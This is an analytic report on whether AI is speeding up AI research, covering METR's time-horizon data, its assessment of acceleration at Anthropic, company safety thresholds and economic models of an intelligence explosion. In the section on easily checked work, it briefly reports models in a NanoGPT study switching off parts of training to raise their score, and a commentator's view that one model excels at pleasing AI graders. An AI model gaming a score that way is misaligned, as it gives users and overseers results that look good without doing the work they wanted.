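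Some of the gap comes from different ways of measuring a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project, and recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project well could be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures refer to experienced researchers, a factor of ten would reduce the gaps to about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI, which is six or seven months of progress on METR's trend. But ten is the top of the range, and with a factor of three the remaining gaps would be more than a year of progress.

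The choice of 80 percent also matters. OpenAI's success rates for two lengths of task allow a rough check. The estimates below assume that the tasks in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, and that one curve of the type METR uses runs through both results.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
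| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

By these estimates, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Naam is therefore right that reliable work has improved slowly, but the same data show fast progress in work that succeeds half the time. The 80 percent estimates are weaker because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

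Reliability could lag like this if agents fail at some kinds of work however short the task is. Suppose they cannot do a quarter of the tasks they receive, perhaps because they lack access to a system or the request makes no sense. Their average success rate can then never reach 80 percent, even if they learn to finish month-long projects among the rest. OpenAI's success rates range from 25 to 79 percent across different kinds of work, which suggests a milder version of this problem. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

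Naam's argument shows that a horizon of 40 hours is a poor guide to how much work a company can safely leave unsupervised, though not that METR's trend is an illusion. The kinds of work AI systems do worst matter more here than their average performance.

### Why easily checked work came first

By late 2026, AI systems were as good as or better than skilled professionals at writing self-contained programs, at much debugging, and at improving a score on a fixed measure when the starting point left enough room. They could propose sensible hypotheses and run small experiments without help. They were less reliable at launching large training runs and working in specialised code. They were clearly worse than good researchers at interpreting weak results and knowing when to abandon an approach, and probably also at choosing what to study.

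The main reason for this order is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and automatic tests supply one quickly. If a test takes one minute, a single computer can score 1,440 attempts at a program every day. If judging whether a research direction was worthwhile takes six months, a project produces two results a year, and luck affects both. Developers can run more projects at once, but each result still takes six months of work.

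How easily a task can be checked also affects whether people delegate it to AI systems and whether they measure performance on it. Benchmarks need answers that a program can score, so they tend to cover the same tasks that are easy to train on. This may be partly why AI systems seem better at programming than at judgment, which few people have measured.

Training on a score can also teach a system to raise its score without doing what the user wanted. In the NanoGPT study, some models switched off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the result without producing a useful method. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression,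 not a measurement. But if developers use AI graders to teach research judgment, they could end up with systems that are mainly good at getting high ratings.

Anthropic is more optimistic. It suggests that AI systems may lack research judgment only for a time, as they once lacked the ability to explain jokes. It also argues that progress may not depend on such judgment. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI systems are already good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress, and they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended.

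## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

When AI makes some tasks ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by much less, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). For example, if AI makes 80 percent of researchers' work ten times faster, a job that took 100 hours takes 28, including 20 on the part AI doesn't help with. Researchers then finish about 3.6 times as many jobs. If AI did its share instantly, they would still finish only five times as many.

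Progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of finished jobs either. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a team with 3.6 times as many ideas but no more chips will leave many of them untested. The elasticity of progress with respect to labour is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, progress speeds up by 3.6 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.7 times. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

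| Share of work made ten times faster | Research labour | Progress, elasticity 0.4 | Progress, elasticity 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |

The higher elasticity comes from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

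AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster research doesn't supply. If half of the improvement comes from added computing power and continues at its old pace, the other half has to come three times as fast for the overall pace to double. That takes about seven times as much research labour at an elasticity of 0.55, and about sixteen times as much at 0.4. An engineer can therefore be right that AI has made her several times as productive while her company's models improve only slightly faster than before.

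### What programmers and researchers report

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

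AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the results probably left out the tasks where it helped most. But the programmers' misjudgement in the first trial is still relevant, because AI companies often estimate the effect of their systems by asking their staff.

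In one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, heavy users of its AI tools estimated their productivity at a median of twice the normal level and a mean of more than three times. The LessWrong commenter wunan didn't believe these figures, partly because of METR's trial. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

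By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal, low-effort Slack polls, and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

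If research labour had risen twelvefold, the two elasticities in the table would imply that algorithmic progress was 2.7 or 3.9 times as fast. But staff may be counting work they would not have done without AI, such as an extra chart or a small internal tool. A twelvefold gain on such work would speed up progress much less than the same gain on the research that limits it. The doubling since Mythos 5 is somewhat more informative than the twelvefold figure itself, because exaggerating both estimates by the same factor would not change the ratio between them, though nobody knows whether staff exaggerate that consistently.

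Measures of output avoid self-assessment but are hard to convert into estimates of research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He adds that this is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

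His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. For example, suppose a one percent increase in code raises research output by a third of a percent. Eight times as much code would then double research output. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in lines is equivalent to only a fourfold increase in code, and research output rises by only about 60 percent.

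### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress at a leading AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on it with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

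Thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces much of METR's public text. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

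METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

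The first range describes the statistical uncertainty in one fitted trend. The second is a subjective judgement that also allows for the index being misleading, but METR's staff still did not all agree with it. Most of those on the project came to hold this view, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text.

Readers can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could publish its general conclusions, but it could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also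 unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

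One reason to trust the assessment is that, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. thezvi also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reasons as in the arithmetic above, since research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growth in computing power.

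### A single jump or a faster trend

A permanent doubling in the rate of progress has very different consequences from a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was far enough ahead of earlier models that either seemed possible. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists some ordinary explanations for its scores. One model might be a fluke. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up. Or it may have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep repeating such an increase.

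Models finished after Mythos can help distinguish a single jump from a doubled pace. In METR's chart, the index rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before. In the six months after Mythos, models should have gained another 7 or 8 points if Mythos was a single jump, or 14 or 15 if the pace had doubled.

Most of the evidence from those months comes from three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, one could still argue from public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and the rate was otherwise unchanged. The internal models rule that out. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the later one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own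 figure of 1.9 to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. All three figures fit within METR's confidence interval, so the rise from one to the next is not evidence that progress accelerated further during those weeks.

Some of the increase may still be a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits the data quite well. The lasting acceleration would then be about two thirds of what METR's trend line implies (an extra 63 percent instead of 90). A handful of models over six months is too little data to tell which version is right. After two more years, METR's rate of 29 points a year would put the index about 8 points higher than the alternative rate of 25, a gap of roughly half a year of progress at the pace before October 2025.

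The choice of baseline matters even more. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was actually 21 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate would be only 1.4 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, in which case the estimate of 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Across all the methods METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

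Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling in the industry's pace of progress in 2026. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend since 2024. The industry's large acceleration came in April 2024, when the best score began to grow about 90 percent faster. Anthropic's progress could accelerate without changing the industry trend if the company started behind its rivals, as Todd suggested. The index also leaves out the internal models on which METR's case partly depends.

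### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and the 80 percent figure is right, without AI it would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. The speed-up from AI is therefore 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7 times, rather than 2. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the speed-up would be about 1.3 times. Both estimates are slightly too low if AI was already helping during the earlier period, as it probably was by 2025.

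METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so it rules out compute growth as the cause of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez considers other causes, including a wave of hiring, a new source of data and a research breakthrough. She says these might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR likewise believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

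OpenAI's history is a problem for this argument. Commenting on METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and they kept rising at that rate. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's own doubling came about a year later and looks much the same, even on Epoch AI's public index. It could have come from the same change in training method, which Anthropic adopted later.

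A new training method can raise the rate of progress for a long time, so the fact that Anthropic's acceleration has lasted is only weak evidence that AI caused it. Under nostalgebraist's explanation, each company gets one doubling from the new method, and progress need not accelerate further. METR may have seen evidence against this in the material Anthropic redacted, but nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether it did.

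Tadepalli accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive but argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers with more ideas need more computing power to test them, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI became more useful. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out.

In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, while doubling only labour increases it by 46 percent, slightly less than half of the total increase. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below 50 percent, and says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

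Tadepalli's way of counting, which gives AI no credit for the extra compute, is more useful for predicting whether AI progress can speed itself up. A company has to pay for chips and wait for them to arrive, whereas better AI systems can do more research on the chips it already has. Giving AI some credit for the extra compute is a fair way to divide up responsibility for the past, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it without AI's help.

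### The case that no explosion is visible

Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that recent data show no such explosion. He reads AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as roughly flat. In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he notes that influential forecasts imply AI systems will complete tasks worth years of human labour within the next year, whereas he estimates that the tasks they complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google are still worth only minutes.

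Naam's results are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also measures what AI can do reliably without help, whereas Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. An agent that often fails can still speed up their work a great deal if they catch its mistakes quickly, even while its 80 percent horizon barely changes.

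Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. Researchers need a few months to change how they work after a new model arrives, and their experiments then take more time to produce a better model. Workplace data and benchmark scores from the same month may therefore reflect the influence of different generations of AI.

But Naam's evidence limits what METR's figure can show. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves models most on those tasks. If AI improves twice as fast at work with a clear answer and no faster at everything else, AECI will show a doubling even though much of AI research has seen no acceleration. METR's summary lists this focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high. It also lists reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI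 has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Thresholds in company policies

Several AI companies have set thresholds for this kind of acceleration in their safety policies and promised stronger precautions once those thresholds are reached. The thresholds differ so much that a speed-up large enough to meet one company's may fall far below another's.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is an agent that is better than human research scientists, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and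 keeps up that pace for several months.

If an assistant doubles a researcher's output, the elasticities in the table imply that reaching the High level would speed up progress by about 1.3 to 1.5 times. The second route to Critical requires progress five times as fast, which would take between 19 and 56 times as much research labour with no extra computing power. A company could therefore spend a long time between the two levels, which is where the roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would fall.

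The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first if it can speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so the company has to decide whether a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.7 times is enough.

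Anthropic's threshold is more precise, and people already disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating this research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring AI development inside the company.

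In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR, which reviewed the public and private versions of the report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In early November, Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, though she had not seen the redacted evidence.

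The second condition is fairly easy to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause, though Tadepalli's argument could still matter if the faster growth came mainly from research compute. The first condition is harder to judge. METR's central estimate is almost exactly two, but its baseline runs until October 2025, by which time AI may already have been helping. A slower baseline from before that help would make the acceleration larger. But the policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained rate of that period, so an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic could not serve as the baseline. If the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models is the better guide, Anthropic is still well short of meeting the first condition.

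The wording also allows Anthropic to cross the threshold by expecting a doubling, before it has measured one. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

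## When faster research becomes self-sustaining

A doubling of the pace of AI progress, like the one METR reported at Anthropic, could last, fade or lead to further acceleration. Better AI adds to research effort, but each advance uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Economists had a way to compare these effects long before AI could do research.

### Jones's equation

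In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the speed of discovery depends on research effort and on the ideas people have already found. In AI, the stock of ideas corresponds to algorithmic efficiency, A, while R stands for research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the model as:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

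The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. But researchers who work at the same time often pursue the same idea or have to wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 41 percent faster.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ / A^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, unless effort increases. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

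A fixed group of researchers will therefore make smaller and smaller percentage gains. For efficiency to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, and this ratio is the return to research, r. With steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. For example, if effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency every nine, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

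An r above 1 doesn't make human research accelerate, because better algorithms don't create more human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed. The research effort then depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run. If doubling efficiency halves the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate, R^λ / A^β, is proportional to A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ − β).

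If λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as efficiency rises.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates both outcomes with a toy example. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

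But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two AI researchers finish in a month and a half. If the third doubling takes four and a half papers, four AI researchers finish in just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but here the workforce grows faster than the work each doubling requires. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In the fading version r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating version it is about 1.7.

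The size of the first speed-up from automation doesn't depend on r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands. If r were 0.7, such an increase would still make progress much faster at first, but the pace would then decline.

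The derivation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an r above 1 is not enough to make faster research self-sustaining if extra labour is a poor substitute for that computing power.

### Estimates of r

No AI laboratory yet runs without human researchers, so Eth and Davidson estimated r from the history of human research. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. Their main evidence was Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

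Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other fields varied more widely, with 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best choice under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of about 4.

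They then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Developers also improve AI after its main training, for example by giving it tools, and they thought this might raise r by up to a factor of two. They allowed for perhaps another factor of two because gaining new abilities is worth more than getting existing ones at a lower cost. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. However, computing power had grown throughout the period they studied, and researchers may have been finding easy gains each time a larger scale became possible. For a world with fixed computing power, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

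The threshold of 1 lies inside that final range, and the adjustments that produced the range are based on judgement rather than measurement. Researcher counts don't measure the researchers' quality. Most of the figures measure how efficiently AI systems are trained, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how efficiently the trained systems run. Much of the support for even the basic formula comes from other technologies, such as solar panels and transistors, so Forethought thinks a mistaken assumption there could overturn the analysis.

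Other researchers have since made their own estimates, among them Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Tadepalli. Tadepalli also cites an estimate for chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate by | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
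| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on Ho and Whitfill's figures. Chan's group concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion after full automation, but stresses that the data are limited.

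Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring the right kind of efficiency. It is based mainly on how fast the computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen. Combined with three estimates of training efficiency, this suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so r is slightly above 1. But computing power for research also grew, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research inputs tripled each year. With their figure, Tadepalli's r would fall to 0.84.

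### Research that still needs people

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes that doing more of one kind cannot fully make up for doing too little of the other.

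Research then accelerates only if the efficiency of AI researchers has an r above 1, as before, and the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks slow everything else down. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Acceleration in this model doesn't require research to become fully automatic, because the human share can keep halving without reaching zero.

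Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. Given the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting return on capability, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the simulations.

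The capability condition may be less likely to be met than these results suggest. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task that is longer. OpenAI's agents fail at some kinds of short task much more often than at others, so extending the horizon may automate less of the remaining work than the model implies.

### How much each ECI point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers research done by people with AI's help. In their baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that finds better algorithms. The condition follows from Jones's equation. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by m percent, the extra effort speeds up discovery by λm percent, and the efficiency gain itself changes the speed by 1 − β percent. The growth rate of efficiency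 rises if the two effects add up to more than 1 percent, which happens when λm is greater than β, or equivalently when r × m is greater than 1.

Full automation with fixed chips is the special case in which m is 1. In general, m depends on how much efficiency adds to ability and how much ability adds to effort, so the condition is:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

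To put numbers into the formula, the economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. If algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

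With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Their evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To average the threshold rate over the same 16 points, the gain would have to be about twelvefold. (The 15 percent is a continuous rate, which amounts to almost 17 percent per point once it compounds.)

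The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well below 1. The true figure may be even lower, because the economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high and because labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes the same share to research, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per ECI point.

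### Why the calibration could be wrong

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ enough to reverse the result. In the table, research inputs are still assumed to triple each year, and only the growth in efficiency varies.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
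| 2.5 times (initial training, leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value the economists use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (all software improvements) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the reported 9 percent would already be enough. Growth in research inputs is just as uncertain, because no company publishes how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The response of 6.5 points is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable, although some algorithmic gains appear only in very large models. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

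The survey and the index scores do not match exactly either. Staff reported the fourfold gain while using Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is to Opus 4.8. Since the index covers many kinds of test, a model could also gain a point by improving at something that hardly helps AI research.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points each raised research effort by 3 percent and the last eight by 15 percent, the total gain would still be nearly fourfold, but the most recent points would roughly meet the condition.

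Another way to estimate this response uses spending instead of surveys. The economists suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Each point would raise total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running them. For the condition to hold, that share would have to be about half if the figure is 30 percent, and practically all if it is 15 percent.

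Companies do not disclose this share, but it is probably growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That fraction could still be small if it started out tiny.

The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported by October 2026 would match the threshold if their model scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they were using a newer internal model that presumably scores higher than that. The doubling since Claude Mythos 5 is a better test. If it took three months, and Anthropic's models were gaining 29 points a year, as on METR's chart, the increase was about 10 percent per point, which is still below 15 percent. This estimate combines informal staff polls with an index whose scale may differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

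Chan and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but were likely approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the same economics paper, so their conclusion is not independent evidence.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of disease. The number compares how much a small gain in AI ability helps further research with how much harder research becomes after that gain. The effects of a gain grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

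The benefit to research depends on the laboratory's processes as well as its model. Suppose a gain in ability could raise research productivity by 3 percent, but only half of that benefit remains after testing, training and integration into the next system. If research has also become 2 percent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 80 percent of the benefit remains, the number rises to 2.4/2, or 1.2, which crosses the threshold of 1 with the same AI model. Burtsev concludes that no fixed level of ability marks the crossing, and that people may still be doing much of the work when it happens.

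In the simplest version of this model, hiring more researchers doesn't move the threshold, because they make progress faster but also reach the harder problems proportionally sooner. The reproduction number can fall below 1 again as a research approach runs out of good ideas, and a new approach can raise it.

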